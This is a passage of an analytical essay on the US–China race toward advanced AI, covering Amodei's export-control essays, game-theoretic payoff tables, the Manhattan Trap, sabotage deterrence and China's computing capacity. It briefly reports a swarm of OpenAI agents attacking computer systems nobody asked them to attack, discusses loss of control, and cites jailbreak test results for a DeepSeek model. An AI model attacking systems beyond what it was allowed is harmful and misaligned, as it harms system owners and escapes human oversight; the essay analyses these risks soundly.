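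In a January 2025 essay, published after DeepSeek's success, Amodei defended export controls on chips. He feared that if China matched American AI, its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. He said he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

By May 2026 Anthropic had estimated, in *2028*, that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes in the chip controls and stopped distillation. The company expected such a lead to deter aggression, give Washington leverage in negotiations and allow developers more time for safety. It warned that in a close race companies would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate.

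Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. But he argued that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Otherwise, Chinese projects would move ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

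In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes American steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his September essay, he says the United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should act against smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants AI companies to improve their security.

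Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but Chhabra estimates that the United States is only six to nine months ahead. It could use its whole lead for safety work and still not have enough time, so it would need either a wider lead or Chinese restraint. That explains why Amodei wants both controls and talks, but the controls may also make China less willing to talk.

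Amodei also assumes that American companies would handle the risks better. Anthropic has some evidence for this. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a well-known jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the test measured safeguards against misuse, not the risk of losing control of AI. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, denies that American companies are carefully preventing misalignment, and Amodei acknowledges incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

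Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown how a better model leads to military domination. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to field large numbers of drones. This objection is fair if the lead in AI is a few months, but it would be weaker if AI could soon design weapons and run factories far better than people can.

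### Could a visible lead dissuade China from racing?

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues for US superiority on grounds that depend less on Chinese aggression. It finds little prospect of US–China cooperation on military norms, state surveillance, genetic engineering or catastrophic risks. Its most hopeful rating, for catastrophic risks, is "medium-low". If China will not cooperate, the report argues, near-equality is dangerous because each side will lower its standards to keep up. It concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible while still promoting norms on military AI.

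A lead might also persuade China that racing is pointless. A country with much more talent, money and industrial capacity could do just enough research to show that it would win a race. The Bush administration applied the same idea to conventional forces in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It wanted American forces to be strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to equal or surpass them. China went on building up its forces anyway. Dissuasion differs from sabotage deterrence, which relies on threats to disable a rival's project.

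Suppose that winning is worth V to the rival, racing costs C, and the rival has a probability q of winning. It will race if qV is greater than C, or equivalently if q is greater than C/V. If V is 10 and C is 2, it will race only if its chance of winning is above 20%. A show of American strength that cut its chance from 30% to 10% would keep it from racing.

People who want a decisive lead also tend to think that AI is extremely valuable, which weakens the argument that such a lead would deter a rival. If the value of winning (V) is 100, the rival needs only a 2% chance of success to keep competing, so a 10% chance is more than enough. Chip controls help by raising the rival's cost of competing (C) and lowering its chance of success (q), but they have to do much more when the prize is so large.

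A rival might also gain from racing even if it is certain to lose. By staying six months behind instead of three years behind, it could defend itself better and sell cheaper versions of the leader's products. If this is worth M, the rival will race whenever qV + M is greater than C. With C still at 2 and M at 3, it will race even if q is zero. Dissuasion therefore works better on a state that cares only about coming first than on one that is afraid of falling far behind.

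It also matters whether the lead looks permanent. AlphaGo's victory showed Chinese strategists that they were behind, but not that they could never catch up, and China's national AI plan followed. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate. He notes that Chinese labs usually follow American ones within months, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Drexel also wrote *Promethean Rivalry*, and his doubts qualify its call for decisive superiority.

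Anthropic itself says that the competition has no finish line, so China would have to accept second place indefinitely, which is harder still. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun. The remark doesn't show whether a government that read it would give up or spend more.

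### Firmness without an expansionist China

Even if China is expansionist, firmness might not restrain it. Hitler was expansionist, and Jervis thought only war would have stopped him. A Chinese government set on primacy might respond to chip controls by building its own chips, or by moving against the United States before the American lead grew. Bauschard thinks a large American lead might make Beijing believe its chance to act was running out.

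Firmness could also work on a China that is not expansionist. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China to bargain for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. A state that only wanted security could also refuse permanent inferiority, and still yield to a threat if the deal offered was fair.

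People also mean different things when they say that firmness works. Chip controls might slow China's progress without making its leaders any more cautious. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and Chinese executives complain of shortages. This is good evidence that controls limit what China can do, but not that a rival facing firm opposition will moderate its demands, as the deterrence model claims.

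### The Chinese version

Chinese officials make much the same argument about the United States. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a normal technical and commercial matter, and accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, quoted in East View Press' *AI for good*, says Washington sees AI leadership as central to its global power and exaggerates a "China threat" to justify containment.

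Days later the ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof of American hegemony. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

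The ministry was defending Chinese companies against an accusation, so its statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the Chinese argument does not depend on those statements, because its best evidence comes from American documents. CNAS calls for "decisive technical superiority". Anthropic hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on trade as well as AI safety. Amodei says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, but an official in Beijing could reasonably ask what would prevent American military dominance.

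A Chinese government that applied the deterrence model to the United States would likewise conclude that it should not trust American restraint, should build up its own strength, and should avoid depending on American chips. If both governments act this way, each will give the other evidence of hostile aims, and the result will look like a spiral even if one of them was right about the other's aims. If both are right, neither can end the rivalry by proving that it is harmless.

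### What would count against the deterrence view

The claim that Beijing wants primacy for its own sake would be hard to sustain if China accepted, without heavy pressure, verifiable limits that kept it from overtaking the United States. It would also be weaker if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did too, despite an easy chance to move ahead. The claim about dissuasion would fail if Chinese spending on AI rose every time the American lead widened, although China might still be expansionist.

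The deterrence model would also be wrong about China if Beijing answered US concessions with restraint of its own, or if it asked for nothing further. Washington has relaxed some chip controls. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026. If Chinese labs bought many of these chips and still did not close the gap, the argument about cumulative assets would weaken too.

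Supporters of the view could explain away much of this evidence. Restraint might be a trick to gain time, and a request for talks might be an attempt to weaken export controls. Anthropic already reads Chinese statements selectively, accepting executives' complaints about chip shortages as sincere but suspecting that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. The executives also have a motive to influence that policy, because they want to buy the chips.

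## The view that the value of arriving first makes both states race

The spiral view attributes the rivalry to fear, and the deterrence view to Chinese ambition. A third view holds that the advantage of getting superintelligence first matters more than either motive. If that advantage would be decisive, the United States and China might race even if each wanted only to be safe and knew the other did too.

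The argument depends on what would happen to the loser. A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can usually still defend itself and try to catch up, but the loser of this race would depend for its safety on the goodwill of the winner's leaders and their successors. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine the United States binding itself in advance, because other countries could no longer enforce its promises once it had won. Washington could perhaps design its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, but it might not want to limit its options. So even if China trusted today's American leaders, it could still be afraid to let them win, and Americans could feel the same about China.

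Many Americans who want to race also distrust Beijing, as Aschenbrenner does, but the argument for racing does not need that distrust. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. None of these requires anyone to be greedy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case, and do so again in a later paper with Rendall.

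### When restraint never pays

In the first payoff table, a security seeker liked mutual restraint best, at 3 points, and racing alone came second, at 2. Suppose a decisive advantage makes racing alone worth 4, because a state that wins need never fear its rival again:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing now earns 1 point more than restraint whatever the rival does, so trust doesn't affect the choice. Even a security seeker might now race, so let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 3p, and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Both states therefore race and get 1 point each, though mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

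The numbers are illustrative, but any numbers ranked in the same order give the same result. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it results from fear instead of greed. Better intelligence about motives would not stop the race, because neither side has misjudged the other.

### What a shared catastrophe changes

Racing could also harm both states, for example through war or loss of control over AI. Let d be the expected loss to each state if either races. It equals the size of the harm multiplied by how much racing raises its probability.

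| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 − d |
| Race | 4 − d | 1 − d |

Restraint is now worth 3p − (1 − p)d. Racing is worth p(4 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d), which comes to 1 + 3p − d. Subtracting the second from the first leaves p × d − 1, so restraint pays only when

p × d ≥ 1

The 1 on the right is what a state gains by racing. The left side is the loss d that mutual restraint avoids, multiplied by the probability p that the rival restrains itself. With d = 2, the trust threshold is 0.5, as in the original table. With d = 4, it falls to 0.25. If d is below 1, a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

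The size of d depends on how leaders compare a catastrophe with defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%, much as some Americans said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. In the table, a government that puts p at 0.5 should hold back only if d is at least 2. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, it should hold back once racing adds a 2% risk of one. If it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing the race, a loss of 3 points here, it should keep racing until the added risk reaches about 67%.

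Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model for RAND, an American think tank. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c. Before subtracting c, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If c is larger, each does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

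Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, and their model does not include trust. Adding the probability p that the rival restrains itself gives the condition p × c ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is the earlier rule with the gain from racing written out.

The value of arriving first gives a country a reason to race only to the extent that racing improves its chance of arriving first. Suppose first place is worth 12 points, second place is worth 2, and a country that races has a 50% chance of arriving first. If it would still have a 40% chance after restraining itself, racing gains it 1 point. If restraint would reduce its chance to 10%, racing gains it 4 points, and the shared cost has to be four times as large to deter it.

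In a longer version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If restraint leaves the countries better off than racing in the meantime, it is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats then faces a long period of retaliation. As AGI comes closer, the final prize matters more and retaliation matters less, so two countries might restrain themselves for years and then race at the end. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a newer RAND work, adds risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

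*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It models the last stage of a race, when each side can deploy AGI and expects the other to do so. Suppose an AGI system has a 90% chance of being safe, a safe one adds 10 to its owner's payoff, deploying subtracts 1, and a catastrophe subtracts 200 from everyone's. A state that deploys expects 9 − 20 − 1, or −12. A state that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system fails, so it expects −20. Both choices lead to an expected loss, but waiting is worse by 8. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected payoffs would be −32 and −40, and the gap would still be 8. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

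Tan's result is consistent with the RAND model. It follows from the rule p × d ≥ 1 when p is zero, because a catastrophe cannot deter a state that expects its rival to cause it anyway. But the result depends heavily on assuming that the rival would immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would instead use a delay to make its system safer, waiting would reduce the risk, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

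A state that believes its own AI is safer has an additional reason to race, which grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. If Washington thought an American system had a 90% chance of being safe and a Chinese one 80%, a catastrophe valued at −200 points would add 20 points to the value of arriving first. Anthropic's argument for an American lead relies partly on such a difference. Beijing could believe the same about its own systems, and then each government's concern for safety would speed up the race.

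Tan finds that the incentive to be first disappears if the winner shares the prize equally. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have both proposed sharing the benefits of advanced AI with countries that accept American terms. However, a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share.

### The Manhattan Trap

Whether a shared danger makes restraint worthwhile depends on how large the danger is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the case for racing should expect it to be very large. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. It derives three dangers from these premises.

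The first danger is war, because a trailing state might attack the leader, as Rendall and his co-authors also warn. The leader could avoid an attack only if the rival had not noticed the danger, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. In the first case, there would be no race. In the second, the leader would have to hide the project, which would be very hard because it would need enormous data centres. In the third, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because the lead shrinks if the rival can steal the leader's research, and the rival has more reason to attack if it cannot.

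The second danger is loss of control. Rivals would probably keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it, so a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very fast. AI would also be hardest to control when it was improving that fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use when a system fails them but its developer would fall too far behind if it stopped.

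Third, the few people who control the winning system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that each state would rather restrain itself if it expected the other to do so, as in the stag hunt. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, the formula from the first section gives a trust threshold of one in nine, or about 11%. If the threshold is that low, even very imperfect inspections could make restraint worthwhile.

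Another example in the same paper supports racing instead. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. The United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, however it turns out. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. On these figures, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that China will not build superintelligence. But they argue that the risks of war and of lost democracy also count against racing. If war added 15 percentage points of risk, for example, the required confidence would fall to 75%. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely each danger is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

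The premises also leave room for a race. A government might want to win before its rival realises what is at stake, so a rival's unawareness does not remove the reason to race and could even be a reason to hurry. The danger to democracy is serious for Americans, but it does not follow from the premise that states put survival first, and it gives the Chinese Communist Party little reason for restraint, except that the party might lose power to whoever ran the AI project. The argument also treats each country as one decision-maker, although competing companies build most of America's advanced AI.

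The strongest part of the argument is the link between a decisive advantage and rapid progress. If one state's AI can leap far ahead of every rival's, people are unlikely to have plenty of time to make it safe. That makes racing very dangerous, but a government might still think losing was worse.

### How much a lead would be worth

The case for racing is much weaker if first place is worth less than its supporters think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with advanced AI might be able to overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems, but not one that was slightly behind. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

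A trailing country can stay close by stealing or distilling the leader's models, or by sabotaging the leader's project. Military power also requires large numbers of drones, as Bauschard points out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that AI might improve its own algorithms quickly enough to turn a small lead into a large one. But they think such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result, in which case no country would have the advantage.

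They adjust a payoff table step by step to show the effect of these doubts. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, racing together 2 and restraining alone 0. They first cut the value of racing together to 1 because a race is dangerous. This gives the table with T = 4 above, in which racing is still better whatever the rival does. They then cut the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint are now equally good if the rival restrains itself.

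Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly say that racing is no longer always better. But it is never worse, and it is still better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. They deduct 1 point for the danger only when both states race, although a catastrophe caused by one racing state would harm both. If the same deduction applies whenever either state races, racing alone is worth 2 and restraining alone −1. The trust threshold is then about 67%, which is high but within a state's reach.

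They also argue that a state's own choice affects what its rival does, since racing can provoke the rival to race and restraint can make mutual restraint look possible. The tables leave this out because they treat p as fixed. Even if racing alone is worth 4 and there is no shared catastrophe, restraint is the better choice if it raises p by at least one third (about 33 percentage points) compared with racing, for example from 30% to 70%. Supporters of the deterrence view would expect China to exploit American restraint instead, in which case p would not rise.

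### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage deterrence is meant to make racing unattractive without relying on trust. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would disable the project rather than wait. It could use covert interference, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should start a project it expects a rival to disable. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

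The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this threat is to stop a project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the arrangement as what would happen by default, as well as something that governments should strengthen. It needs several conditions:

- Each side can see roughly what the other is building.
- Each side can disable a dangerous project, and both know it.
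- Both can tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services.
- Neither side makes its projects invulnerable.
- Rational governments, not rogue groups, control the largest stocks of AI chips.

In the payoff table, sabotage makes racing alone less rewarding and restraining alone less dangerous. Suppose racing alone is again worth 4 without sabotage, but a state that restrains itself has a two-in-three chance of disabling a racing rival, which leaves both states with 1. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average, and restraining alone about 0.67. Restraint was never the better choice without sabotage, but now it is when trust is above 25%.

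The calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage leads to war, and it assumes that states attack a rival's projects only when the rival is really racing. If fear of mistaken attacks cut the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, restraint would be worth no more than racing, even to a state that completely trusted its rival to hold back. The threat of sabotage therefore has to come with a credible promise to leave a restrained rival alone. Otherwise it could frighten a state that only wants security into the spiral that Jervis described.

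### What each side could see

Knowing which projects to attack may be the hardest part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out four difficulties. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm may matter as much, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Progress may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. AI development is spread across many companies and sites. The spying needed to monitor a project also makes it easier to steal, so the other side may not tolerate being monitored.

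Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China bought large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook them for part of a superintelligence project, Washington might attack something harmless. If it missed a real breakthrough, it might never get another chance to act. Each side might also strike first because it expected the other to strike soon.

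Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise part of this problem. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and suggest AI inspectors could one day report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers objects that these tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments could get better at monitoring and disabling rival projects. Better monitoring would make mistakes less likely, but being more able to disable a rival's projects could also make a surprise attack more tempting.

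### Red lines and escalation

Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide when to act. AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is an unmistakable event. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to intervene. Even AI's ability to improve itself, a possible red line, develops gradually.

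A threat may still deter when its threshold is unclear. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and Delaney thinks this uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A government could also begin with limited sabotage to show where its limits lie, which would leave time to negotiate. But limited sabotage shows resolve only if the target notices it and knows who did it, so covert attacks would be a much weaker signal.

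The risk of escalation is harder to answer. China would have to fear American retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil, and data centres serve ordinary businesses and the military as well as AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become secure against hackers and spies, missiles might be the only means of enforcement left, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre. To reduce this risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping large data centres away from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. It compares such an agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. But the tighter security that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want against theft would also make sabotage harder.

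The arrangement might not last in any case. Better algorithms and chips could eventually let developers work without huge data centres, which would leave less for a rival to find and disable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might slow the most advanced projects but could not stop progress permanently. They do not reject deterrence, because a race would also risk nuclear war, and they are unsure which risk is greater.

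Delaney gives a rough estimate that the threat or use of sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. It multiplies three probabilities:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out serious sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
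| All three | About 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and multiplying them understates how much the last two depend on each other. As Delaney says, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back. Still, an estimate of 25% is far too low to treat sabotage deterrence as the default.

Some critics prefer approaches that do not rely on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become better at withstanding AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the payoff table, resilience raises the value of restraining alone. This would lower the trust threshold for a state that ranked mutual restraint first, but it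 could not by itself stop a race while racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3.

### Would either side attack first?

Sabotage deterrence and the Manhattan Trap both assume that a losing state might attack. Some evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about a race to build transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 report on the game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The report's explanation is that other states could see the winner's AI as a threat to their existence unless a treaty protected their autonomy.

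The games are weak evidence of what governments would do. The players knew they were in a race for powerful AI, while real leaders may never be sure of that, and the players' choices put no real city at risk. Even an exact count of how often players attacked would reflect the players and the game's rules more than the probability of war. The games are more useful for showing how a war might start, and these suggest that a guarantee for the loser could matter.

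Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach the calmer conclusion that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They examined three scenarios in which a state might go to war, either to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack based on a forecast.

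This counts against the first danger in the Manhattan Trap, in which the trailing state attacks. It is less of a problem for sabotage deterrence, since a state unwilling to start a war might still hack a data centre. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of its work on preventive attack, adds that uncertainty could lead leaders to act early because they feared the worst, or to hold back because they could not tell how large or near the danger was.

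Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND research that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and asks whether it is wise to inform policymakers about it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, the prize might explain why the United States races but not why China does. Convincing them that superintelligence was near could make them more willing to accept limits, because they would see a larger shared danger, or could draw them into the race for a prize they now valued more.

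## What the evidence says about each state's aims

The spiral view assumes that both states are security seekers, and the deterrence view assumes that China is not. Nobody can observe a government's aims directly, so scholars infer them from its leaders' statements, its spending and its behavior. They were already debating China's aims with this evidence long before anyone spoke of an AI race, and that older debate shows how much each kind of evidence can settle.

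### China's aims in general

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue in *What Does China Want?* that China is an inward-looking status quo power concerned mostly with the stability of its regime. They reject the common belief that it is a rising hegemon eager to replace the United States. They see its aims as long-standing and limited to its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. According to the Sinica Podcast, which interviewed the three scholars, their evidence comes from more than 12,000 articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and over 300 speeches by Xi Jinping. Using so many sources reduces the risk of basing the argument on a few alarming quotations.

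The main weakness is that these texts are public, and a government that hoped to displace the United States would have good reasons not to say so publicly. The newsletter Pekingnology defends the approach, arguing that what a state repeatedly tells its own people shapes their beliefs, so its leaders may suffer politically if they depart from it. This is persuasive about Taiwan, where a leader who backed down would look weak at home, but less so about ambitions the Party has never mentioned, because a leader who adopted one would not be breaking a promise.

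Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Long Game* (2021), arguing that China has worked since 1989 to displace the American-led order. In his account, China began by blunting American power in Asia, started building its own influence there after the 2008 financial crisis, and has expanded worldwide since about 2016. Doshi searched party document collections, memoirs and speeches that leaders gave to officials and diplomats for statements of strategy. He then checked whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed when the texts did.

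Texts written for officials are harder to dismiss as propaganda, and Doshi strengthens his case by comparing them with conduct. But he chose them for their strategic content, so it is hard to know how typical they are. The texts also don't settle the motive. On his account, the strategy began when the Tiananmen Square protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was a threat, and a state that only wanted to be safe might have done much the same.

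Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) published replies to Kang and colleagues in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. Not all the replies were hostile. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, calls the original article a much-needed challenge to the consensus. ChinaMed (2026), an Italian research project, looks at China's conduct instead of its words. It argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, China has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger, and that Kang and colleagues seriously neglect its clashes with neighbours. Conduct is harder to fake than a speech, but bolder conduct could mean either that China wants more than it used to or that it can now do more to get what it always wanted.

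China's aims may be limited, as Kang and colleagues argue, but a state with limited aims can still be expansionist in Jervis's sense. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, but Taipei and Washington would see taking it by force as a gain at someone else's expense, even if Chinese leaders had no further aims.

### What China wants from AI

None of this research was mainly about AI. Chinese policy documents are fairly clear about the country's aims for the technology. Chan, a technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to speed up the rest of the economy and are not aiming for AGI. The 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative both promote its use in factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices. Two months later, in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really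 in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" and compared their approach to their earlier efforts to spread computers and the internet.

David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared with Chan, agreed that "race" oversimplifies the rivalry. But he thought the idea was more deeply built into Chinese politics than into American politics, and that American officials tend to use it to justify policies they already favour. A state with little interest in AGI can still be dangerous, and Chan's testimony also mentions that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

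Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that they are pursuing AI that can improve itself. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of self-improvement "very plain", according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post suggests that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This is compatible with Chan's view, which was mostly about officials. Company leaders have investors and recruits to impress, so their ambitions are weak evidence of what Beijing wants, though Beijing has not stopped them.

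### The computing gap

A bid for superintelligence would probably need enormous computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training a leading model could take millions by 2030. Nobody knows how many chips superintelligence would take, or whether better algorithms could greatly reduce the number needed. Still, a country planning to reach it by the American approach of scaling up computing power would want sites with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and soon millions.

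Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Capacity had more than quadrupled by August 2026, at a total cost of about $6.4 billion.

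One site is a poor measure of a country's computing power, and Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology website, cites a South China Morning Post report that this rented capacity will nearly triple by the end of 2027. All figures in the table are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Computing capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
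| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| Colossus 2, as implied by the 7% estimate | About 1.2 million |
| Foreign capacity rented by China, 2026 | 1 million |
| Foreign capacity rented by China, projected for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million |

China rents about 12 times as much computing power abroad as Horinger provides. That is enough to train strong models, but rented chips would be a poor choice for a secret national project, because a foreign provider could notice the project or cut off its access.

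The national totals are also lopsided. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' share at about 10%. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Feith's figures imply that American production will be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China's whole usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

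### Modest aims or a shortage of chips?

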